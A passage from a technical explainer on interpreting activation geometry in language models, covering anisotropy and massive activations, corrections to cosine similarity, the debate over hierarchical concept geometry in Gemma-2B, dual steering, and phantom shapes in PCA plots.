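| Replacing each entry by its rank within the activation | The order of the entries | Their sizes, and straight lines and planes | 0.004 | ±0.004 |

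Centering is the least damaging correction, but its result depends on which activations are averaged. Subtracting the mean of the four toy seasons changes the cosine of spring and autumn from −0.8 to −1. Centered vectors sum to zero, so the vectors in a small set must point away from one another to some extent. If all n vectors have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(n − 1), which is −1/6 for the seven days of the week regardless of what the network has learned. Subtracting the mean of a large sample of ordinary text instead avoids this.

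Standardizing and ranking both depend on the axes, so rotating the activations first would give different scores. That makes them suitable for rogue dimensions, which lie along single axes, but less suitable for a dominant direction spread over many coordinates. Standardizing also gives a coordinate that contains only noise the same weight as any other, and it leaves correlations between coordinates in place. (Full whitening removes those too, with side effects for angles.)

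Removing principal components works whichever axes the activations are expressed in, but the researcher has to choose how many to remove, and the removed components may contain the concept under study. In the toy example, removing the first component maps spring and autumn to the same point.

To compare the corrections, Timkey and van Schijndel measured how well the models' similarity scores matched people's ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardizing worked best, improving the match in all layers except BERT's early ones. Centering alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary strongly, as the switching coordinate does. Removing seven components was generally effective, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still matched people's ratings poorly. Using ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing did.

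Earlier studies had reported that the last layers of these models barely reflect word meaning. With standardized activations, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent decline came from the similarity score. This match shows that the late layers contain information about word meaning, but not that the network itself uses standardized cosine similarity.

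### When cosine loses to rank-based measures

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested when the choice of similarity measure matters by comparing 19 measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. The tests used seven data sets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. Parupudi sorted the models by the share of total variance in each model's most variable coordinate, and called the nine models with a share above 1% "crowded".

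On the ten other models, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. On the crowded models, the margin was 0.055. Picking the best of 18 alternatives after the fact would inflate that margin, but the rank-based measure alone gained 0.053 over cosine. Measures that add up absolute differences between coordinates also did well, because they don't square large differences. Euclidean distance does square them, and it was slightly worse than cosine. Scaling all vectors to length one hardly changed the gains, so they did not come from vector length.

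The shape of a model's embedding space predicted the gain from the alternatives better than its type of training did. The alternatives helped with E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite being trained with a cosine objective, but not with multilingual BERT, which is well spread without such training. Across all 19 models, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of variance in the top coordinate. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

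Parupudi then removed the ten largest principal components from every model. On the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions held useful information.

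This is good evidence that a few dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes whatever else they contain. The vectors in this study represent whole sentences, mostly short English ones. For activations of single tokens, measuring the variance shares in the layer being studied is safer than relying on the 1% threshold. Anisotropy also varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token embeddings of six recent large language models and reports that those of GPT-OSS-120B are about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model's.

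### What the next layer receives

Cosine similarity ignores length, which fits the fact that RMSNorm hides an activation's length from the next part of a layer. Leaving out the learned weights, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write RMSNorm for an activation h with d coordinates as

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

Every activation comes out with length √d, which is about 27.7 for 768 coordinates and 64 for 4,096.

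LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the activation's own entries. This differs from centering, which subtracts each coordinate's average over many tokens. In the first example, the entries of an activation average only about 30/768 = 0.04, so subtracting their average barely changes the dominant coordinate, and the cosine after LayerNorm is still about 0.54.

The normalization's learned weights can change the cosine a lot. In the same example, RMSNorm divides every entry by about 1.47, which turns 30 into 20.4 and shrinks the typical size of the other entries from 1 to 0.68. If the learned weight is 0.05 for the first coordinate and 1 for the rest, the first entry becomes about 1, and the expected cosine of two tokens falls to 0.003. The cosine in the residual stream is still 0.54, but the vectors that the next layer receives are nearly orthogonal. That layer's weight matrix can change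 the cosine again, so we can measure how similar two activations are for a particular layer by computing the cosine after its normalization and weight matrix.

Timkey and van Schijndel found this kind of mismatch in real models. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

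The experiment set the coordinate's learned scale and offset in the normalization layer to zero. GPT-2 normalizes before each part of a layer, so this keeps the coordinate's value from reaching the next part but leaves its effect on the divisor. A large coordinate still shrinks all the others (from 1 to 0.68 in the example above), even if the next part gives it no weight. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 hardly uses the coordinate's content at that point, but not that the model would behave the same without the coordinate.

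### Removing very large activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied single values that are much larger. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of some 40,000 values in a layer were massive. These values always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The outlier coordinates that Dettmers described are large at many tokens, and none of them coincided with the coordinates of massive values in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B.

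Massive values can make the activations of different words look nearly identical. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,600 and the others around 0.2, RMSNorm turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.005, so hardly anything specific to the token remains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, activations with massive values have cosine similarities close to 1 even when they come from different tokens. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive values when placed first in the text. A researcher who feeds in the names of the weekdays one at a time, with nothing before them, may therefore find that their activations are nearly identical in the middle layers. The researcher can avoid this by putting other text before each word and leaving the first token out of the sample.

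The same team traced the values to one or two early layers. In these layers, when a token's activation aligns with a particular direction, the MLP amplifies it roughly in proportion to the square of how closely the two align. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers until a late layer adds values of opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the source to the normalization and MLP weights of a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to one coordinate of that MLP's input, whose position is fixed in each model.

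Deleting a coordinate while the model runs can ruin its predictions, even though deleting it from a copy of the activations before computing cosines doesn't affect the model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm, and replacing the massive values with their averages over many texts left perplexity at 5.47. The model's predictions evidently depend on the presence of these values but not on their variation, so the values work like a constant that training could have stored as an ordinary bias term.

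Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models, with a special start token before each text. Some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive values set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
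| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive values. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. Ordinary inputs never produce a zero in these positions, so a collapse after zeroing may partly reflect an off-manifold activation. Anyone who removes a large coordinate to test its role should also try replacing it with its average.

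The massive values also affect the geometry of the other tokens. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that these sinks disappeared in LLaMA3-8B when the first layer's MLP was blocked from adding its output to the start token. The model's activations for a text normally collapse onto very few directions in the middle layers, and the intervention prevented this collapse too. A low dimension measured across a whole text may therefore be due to a single token.

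### Defect, by-product or function

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the reasons: anisotropy makes similarity scores less informative, complicates probing, and seems to arise partly because training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction. Standardizing improves the match with human ratings, which fits this view. But the improvement shows only that raw cosine is a poor measure, and a transformer doesn't compute raw cosines between its activations.

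Others see high average cosines as a by-product of the architecture or of training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found them in models that process characters, speech and images, so rare words cannot be the only cause. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested had low averages, but so did a few image transformers. Even an untrained transformer block slightly raised the average cosine of random inputs. They also found that adding a common offset to all inputs made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. They suggest that training favors such sharp attention and produces the offset in the process. We cannot tell from average cosines alone whether a few coordinates were responsible in these models too.

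Bernas and colleagues report that in two families of language models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. The correlation was weak or absent in EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words.

Evidence beyond the zeroing experiments also suggests that large values are functional. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that massive activations appear together with resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. They propose that large values keep activations away from points where the network's behavior changes abruptly. This association doesn't establish which causes the other.

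*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the by-product view, in which large values appear because the residual stream has to serve as both a workspace and the final answer. Vemula split the stream into two, one for each purpose, in a model with 290 million parameters. The answer stream still developed an outlier coordinate, which was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, and Vemula concludes that the model needs it. But the coordinate was only 7 times as large as the median one, compared with 28 times in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's outlier was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is doubtful that the split-stream model developed the same kind of outlier.

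Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on whether models need massive values. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The standard model had a largest value of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a second normalization at the output of each part of a layer reduced the largest value to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. A variant that normalized only queries and keys on the input side had a largest value of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks remained in both. Training without weight decay raised the largest value to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. A transformer can therefore learn equally well without massive values, and their size is mostly a by-product of design choices. Many finished models still rely on them, however, and collapse when they are removed.

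*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that the outlier coordinates in the last layer of many language models serve to raise the scores of frequent words. Other coordinates can jointly outweigh them when a rarer word is needed. A raw cosine in such a layer therefore partly measures how strongly two activations favor common words. There is good reason to remove that component when comparing the meanings of two words, but doing so when studying how the model chooses its next word would remove part of the mechanism being studied.

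## Judge whether perpendicular directions mean anything

Once no oversized coordinate dominates the cosines, many pairs of directions in a network are almost perpendicular. That angle alone doesn't show that the network represents the corresponding concepts separately. A dispute over the words for animals in Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, illustrates why.

### Why independent concepts might be perpendicular

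Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, build on the team's earlier work on gender and language. The argument starts from what a concept's direction should do. Adding a gender direction v to the final activation should make "queen" more likely relative to "king". It shouldn't change the odds between "king" and its French translation "roi", because gender and language can vary freely. Scores are inner products with the unembedding vectors u, so adding v changes the log odds of "roi" over "king" by

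v · (u(roi) − u(king)).

This has to be 0. The condition does not describe a right angle between gender and language, even though the difference in parentheses is itself a direction for language. The difference works like a probe, while v is a steering vector, and the two transform differently when the coordinates change.

The team therefore moves both into one space. If we subtract a fixed vector from every unembedding vector, multiply the results by an invertible matrix A, and multiply the activations by the transpose of A's inverse, then for any given activation all the scores shift by the same amount. The softmax ignores such a shift, so the model's predictions stay the same. Among all possible matrices, the team wants one that makes freely combinable concepts perpendicular and gives each concept a single direction for both reading and steering. They call the resulting inner product a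 causal inner product, and they estimate A by whitening the vocabulary:

g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u(y) − ū).

Here ū and Cov(u) are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted once. After whitening, these vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

A category such as "animal" has no natural opposite, so it needs a vector of its own. Ideally, this vector has the same positive inner product with every animal word and an inner product of 0 with every other word. If its inner products with "cat" and "dog" differed, adding the vector would also favor one word over the other. The vector's squared length is set equal to the inner product it shares with all animal words. Park and colleagues derive two predictions from this definition.

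The first concerns hierarchies. A push toward animals shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so

v(animal) ⊥ v(mammal) − v(animal).

The vector for mammals is then the vector for animals plus a perpendicular offset. The mammal vector is not perpendicular to the animal vector, nor to the bird vector, which also contains the animal vector.

The second prediction is that categories form a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension. Three categories form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. If three category vectors lay on one line, no direction along it could make one category more likely without changing the odds between the other two. A simplex is a type of polytope, a flat-sided shape spanned by its corners.

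To test the predictions, the team took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from other words. The offsets were close to perpendicular to their parent vectors throughout the hierarchy. Results for the larger LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

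They also calculated the effect of adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. On average, this raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 and changed the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a shift of that size changes the odds by a factor of 3.4, so the odds for many individual pairs rose or fell substantially. The result is the same in every context, because the original activation cancels when the log odds before the addition are subtracted from those after it. The calculation therefore measures the same angles again, without observing the model producing text.

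### The same pictures from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), ran the original code on other inputs. They first tried a list of emotion words. In a plot with sadness on one axis, the words for joy clustered around 0, although one might expect the opposite of sadness to have negative values. They also tried five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and got the same right angles and simplices as with the animal words. The animal words still gave this geometry when a random, untrained matrix replaced Gemma's unembedding. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

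The simplest part of their argument concerns random vectors. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates. About 95% of random pairs meet at an angle between 87.5° and 92.5°.

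Whitening can also create right angles. Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, with the vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The first two have a cosine of 0.8. The variance is 4.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.5 along the diagonal (1, −1). If we use the two diagonals as axes and divide by the standard deviations, the vectors become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first two are now perpendicular, and they would be no matter what the tokens meant.

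In a large vocabulary, whitening fixes the typical angle between token vectors in advance. Let g and g′ be the whitened vectors of two tokens drawn at random. The variance in every direction is 1, so for a given g, the average of (g · g′)² over all g′ is the squared length of g. That squared length averages d, the sum of d variances of 1. A typical inner product is thus about √d and a typical squared length is d, so their ratio is again 1/√d. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, their cosines have the same overall spread as those of random vectors, whether or not the network has learned anything. Individual pairs of words can still be much closer than this, so any evidence of meaning has to come from which pairs are close.

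If a model has at least as many coordinates as tokens, whitening can make all the tokens perpendicular to one another (apart from the slight negative cosines that centering causes). Golechha and colleagues point out that the prediction about hierarchies then holds for any made-up hierarchy. Let a, b and c be perpendicular unit vectors for three tokens. Suppose all three tokens are "bleggs" but only the first is a "lant". The vector for bleggs is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for lants is a, so the offset between them is (2a − b − c)/3. Its inner product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as coordinates, so the argument applies to it only approximately.

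A finding that five categories form a simplex is unsurprising, because almost any five points would form one. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and five random points in 2,048 dimensions form a four-dimensional simplex with probability 1. The region between the corners, called their convex hull, has no volume in the full space, just as a triangle has no volume in three dimensions, so a sixth random point almost never falls inside it.

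### How the plots and controls were built

A reader who commented on the critique raised a problem that affects both the original plot and the critique. In the original plot, mammal words appear at the upper right, high on both the animal axis and the mammal axis, but they would land there anyway because they helped determine both axes. Judging by the code, the vertical axis was the part of the mammal vector perpendicular to the animal vector, so the right angle on the page is automatic too. The plot of nonsense words was built the same way, with one axis from all the random categories and the other from the first category. Its resemblance to the animal plot shows that such plots are uninformative, but not that real and random categories have the same geometry.

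Kiho Park replied to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, objecting that its emotion plot did not use the vector for joy. When he estimated that vector from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, so these two were not perpendicular either. The positive cosine between joy and sadness fits the original theory, in which both contain a vector for emotion.

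The critics expected a negative cosine, and they worry that steering in both directions would be impossible if a transformation hid opposites. By their account of an email exchange, Park's team replied that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. In the team's framework, the opposition appears in the difference between the two vectors. Adding that difference favors one emotion and subtracting it favors the other, so steering both ways doesn't require a negative cosine.

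Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The published version includes a control that shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that each category keeps its list of words but the vectors no longer match them. Park and colleagues report the following results:

| Measurement | Gemma-2B's vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Position of held-out words along their category's vector (ideally 1) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
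| Cosine between related categories, such as mammals and birds | Reflects closeness in WordNet | Near 0 |
| Cosine between offset and parent, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between offset and parent, using a separate random 70% of the words for each category | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The held-out words matter because a category of 100 words is small compared with 2,048 dimensions. For almost any 100 vectors in that space, some direction has exactly the same inner product with all of them. Only words left out of the estimate can therefore show that the category has something in common.

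In the third row, the shuffled vectors pass the test because parent and child share words. The paper explains this with averages, which are similar to its actual estimates. Suppose a parent category has n words with random, nearly perpendicular vectors of squared length d, and a child category has m of these words. The parent's average has a squared length of d/n. Only the m shared words contribute to the inner product of the two averages, so it is also md/(mn) = d/n. The offset from parent to child therefore has an inner product of 0 with the parent. A child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would pass if the parent list contained those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

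Using separate samples breaks this link. A parent average over 70% of the words has a larger squared length, d/(0.7n), but its inner product with the child's average is still about d/n, so the offset has a negative cosine with the parent. For random vectors and a parent with three times as many words as the child, that cosine is −0.19, which matches the roughly −0.2 in the table. Gemma's real vectors stay near 0, so shared words can't fully explain them.

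But part of this result also follows from arithmetic. If a parent category consists entirely of its subcategories, its average is the average of theirs, weighted by size. The weighted offsets therefore sum to 0, and so do their inner products with the parent, whatever the vectors are. The individual inner products don't have to be near 0. If mammals were more typical animals than insects, for example, the mammal offset could have a positive inner product with the animal vector and the insect offset a negative one. The informative finding is that most individual offsets are nearly perpendicular to their parents.

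Another control in the published version replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category, which moves the cosine far from 0. This is expected in high dimensions, where unrelated vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular. If a child c and an unrelated parent p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. Near-orthogonality alone would therefore make the prediction about hierarchies fail, so the critics' explanation must also include shared words. But any unrelated parent would move the cosine away from 0, so the control does little to separate shared meaning from shared words.

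### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that words in the same category share a component. It passes the test on held-out words, and neither high dimension nor whitening would make related categories resemble each other more than unrelated ones. The test with separate samples gives some support for the right angle between parent and offset, but only in whitened coordinates. When Park and colleagues centered the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer near 0.

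The simplices are not evidence of anything on their own. A commenter on the first version of the critique repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, though their corners were closer to the center than those of the animal categories. The corners' distance from the center may therefore be more informative than the shape. As Park notes, the theory also predicts that each category's tokens concentrate at one corner, whereas the actual tokens are somewhat dispersed.

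Even the part that reflects meaning may come from which words occur together in the text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built vectors from the single assumption that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. The offsets in this model were also nearly perpendicular to their parents, and shuffling the parents destroyed the pattern. The right angles therefore don't prove that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

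All of this concerns the unembedding, the last step of the network. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. The method also needs concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can't handle Babe Ruth as a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives this example and uses a different method, which learns linear maps from a child concept's activation at one layer to its parent concept's at a later one.

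### Right angles and probabilities

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives a reason to doubt that any single inner product is enough, even at the final layer. The earlier tests compared log odds between pairs of tokens, but constant log odds don't guarantee constant probabilities.

Suppose a model continues "He is my" with the probabilities in the first column below, and we add a direction that raises the score of "mother" by 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

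| Next word | Before | After adding the direction | Ideal change of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| mother | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| friend | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| colleague | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The odds of "friend" against "colleague" are still 3 to 2, so the direction passes the log-odds test for this pair. But both words have lost two thirds of their probability, whereas ideally probability would move only from "father" to "mother".

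The 2026 paper therefore measures the distance between two activations by the difference between the probabilities they produce, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small step δ from an activation h, this divergence is approximately

½ δᵀ Cov(u | h) δ,

where Cov(u | h) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability. The earlier whitening used one covariance for the whole vocabulary and counted every token equally. Here the covariance changes with the context. If the model is nearly certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", only the difference between these two matters much, and a step that separates "cat" from "dog" has almost no length. Two directions can be perpendicular under the vocabulary-wide inner product and not under the one for a particular sentence.

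This also suggests a different way to steer. The usual method adds a probe's weight vector β to the activation. Dual steering, as the team calls its alternative, adds β to the average unembedding vector under the model's current prediction. In practice, it takes small steps Δh that satisfy

Cov(u | h) Δh = εβ,

with a small ε and a correction for cases where the covariance matrix has no inverse. The team proves that, among all activations with a given probe reading, this method reaches the one whose predictions differ least from the original in KL divergence. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the output, the method disturbs the other concepts as little as possible.

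Park and colleagues compared the usual steering method with dual steering in Gemma-3-4B. When they steered verbs toward the third person, the usual method temporarily gave high probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions, the usual method promoted a picture containing both animals when steering from cats to dogs. Dual steering preserved the probabilities of unrelated outputs better overall. The usual method sometimes also kept the KL divergence of those probabilities low, often when the direction came from a difference between average activations, but it could still change how the unrelated outputs ranked.

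### Whether perpendicular directions can change independently

Two perpendicular directions can affect each other because later layers process them together. Normalization alone can cause this, because every coordinate affects the divisor. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), with one concept along each axis. Erasing the first concept raises the second one's value after RMSNorm (without learned weights) from 1.13 to 1.41, a 25% increase. An MLP neuron that reads the first direction and writes to the second would couple them more directly.

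Curvature can also couple two properties. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model learned to predict numbers with the right mean and spread. Activations for different means lay along one curve and those for different spreads along another, and the team describes the two curves as orthogonal based on a PCA plot. Yet when they moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700, the predictions at 500 had far too large a spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

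Research on refusal has produced a stricter test of independence than a right angle. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) used gradients to search for directions that control whether a model refuses a request, and found several where earlier work had described one. Some of these directions were perpendicular but still influenced each other under intervention. The paper therefore calls two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged across the layers under study. Unlike the angle between the directions, this test accounts for effects in later layers. The search also found refusal directions that passed it, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a cosine of 0.

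## Rule out shapes created by PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Claims about curves and clusters usually start from a two-dimensional plot of activations that have thousands of coordinates. Some arcs, loops and separate clusters in these plots appear in almost any data that change gradually, and others come from the way the plotting method treats distances.

### A path that never turns back

Suppose an activation starts at (0, 0, 0) and takes three steps of length one, each along a different axis. No coordinate ever decreases. The first principal component of the four points is the direction (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) and the second is (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The points have these positions along them (subtracting the mean would only shift the plot):

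| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.21 | −0.71 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.71 | 0 |

The plot is a U that accounts for 88% of the variance. Any three perpendicular steps of equal length produce the same U, so the shape isn't evidence that the network entered an intermediate state and left it again. The path goes down and comes back up on the second component because that component is the third coordinate minus the first, rescaled. PCA finds this combination because the points differ along it.

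PCA produces waves from longer sequences. Let h₁, …, hₙ be centered activations in some order, such as by layer, training step or time in a recording, and let G be the matrix of their inner products. The positions of the points along each principal component form an eigenvector of G, a list of n numbers that multiplication by G only rescales. The scaling factor is proportional to the variance along that component.

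If the activations change gradually and at a steady pace, the inner product of two of them depends mainly on how far apart they are in the sequence. Call it c(s) for a separation of s, with c falling as s grows. Now multiply G by the wave cos(ωj), ignoring the ends of the sequence for a moment. The points s places before and s places after point i have the same weight c(s), and

cos(ω(i − s)) + cos(ω(i + s)) = 2 cos(ωi) cos(ωs).

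The result at point i is therefore

cos(ωi) · [c(0) + 2c(1) cos ω + 2c(2) cos 2ω + …].

The bracket is the same for every i, so the wave is an eigenvector. The bracket is largest for slow waves, because cos(ωs) stays close to 1 over the separations where c(s) is large. The first principal component is therefore the slowest wave, and later components are faster waves.

In a closed sequence, such as the days of the week, this is exact. Each frequency below the highest possible one gives a cosine and a sine with equal variance, which together draw a circle. In an open sequence, which has two ends, the components are close to half a wave, one whole wave, one and a half waves and so on. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Statisticians call this shape a horseshoe. Plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other gives a Lissajous curve,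 and Karkada and colleagues use word statistics to predict such curves for ordered concepts.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyzes a horseshoe in a map of the US House of Representatives based on votes from 2005. It shows that a hidden ordering of the data is enough to produce this shape when only the distances between near neighbors carry information. In such cases the ordering is real, but the bend adds no information.

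In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn alerted neuroscientists to the problem by showing that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that contain no oscillation, if the signals are smooth in time or space or slightly shifted relative to one another. In their commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that very different data sets can therefore have similar components. They add that jPCA, a method designed to look for rotations, has found rotations where none exist.

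Small time shifts can make PCA find a second component when there is only one signal. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which all neurons follow the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i is early by a small time τᵢ. Its response is approximately aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t), where aᵢ is its strength and z′ is the slope of z. PCA then finds a second component shaped like the slope, which rises and falls. The same could happen with activations if a researcher lines up prompts by token position and the relevant word comes slightly earlier in some of them.

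### What a random walk would give

A random walk is a useful baseline for any ordered data with memory. Each position is the previous one plus a random step. In high dimension the steps are nearly perpendicular, as in the toy example, so the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the share of the variance that component k has in a long walk:

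6 / (π²k²).

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula and the predicted Lissajous curves. For a closed walk, which ends where it started, the waves come in pairs, and the same calculation gives the second row below.

| Random walk | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | First two together | Plot of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
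| Open | 61% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 76% | Horseshoe |
| Closed | 30% | 30% | 8% | 8% | 61% | Circle |

Here, steps with no pattern produce a two-component plot that captures three quarters of the variance, which would normally seem convincing. The shares of variance hardly depend on the length of the walk. A closed walk with only seven points would put 66% of its variance into a ring, with the points in the right order.

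Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with the path that the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, take during training. The path's projections strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component explained an even larger share of the variance, which suggests a steady drift. They also studied random walks with a pull toward a central point. A weak pull changed the curves little, but a strong one made them unrecognizable because the walk's position soon stopped depending on its earlier positions. Phantom curves therefore appear only when earlier positions affect later ones over a good part of the sequence.

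Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the activations at any layer include what earlier layers added. If the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B added unrelated vectors of similar length, a PCA plot of one token's activations from layer to layer would still show a horseshoe. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* describes how people have mistaken the first component in plots like this for a process that builds up with depth, and the second for one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The post also describes its author's similar mistake of attributing curves in plots from a sampling algorithm to a hidden bias in the sampler.

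A Lissajous curve can also hide a real circle. Networks trained on modular addition often represent the numbers on several circles at once, each with a different frequency. If the first principal component comes from one circle and the second from another, the plot doesn't look circular. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this explains all the non-circular plots that an earlier study left as open problems. The evidence is a Fourier transform of each component, which measures how much of each frequency it contains. Two components with the same frequency form a circle. In an open sequence, such a pair is a reason to take the circle seriously, because smoothness alone gives every component a different frequency.

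### Evidence from outside the plot

Two studies of neural networks explicitly considered phantom oscillations. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learn a vector for each number, and the numbers lie along a helix in the first three principal components of these vectors.

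The team offered two reasons to trust the components. First, when they kept only the first few components of the activations and ran the rest of the network, it still predicted binding energies nearly as well. This shows that the leading components carry information the network needs, but it is weaker evidence for the helix, because the leading components of any smooth arrangement hold most of the information about order. Second, the learned components look different from phantom components, which each have one frequency, with the slowest ones explaining the most variance. For example, the learned components separate even proton numbers from odd ones.

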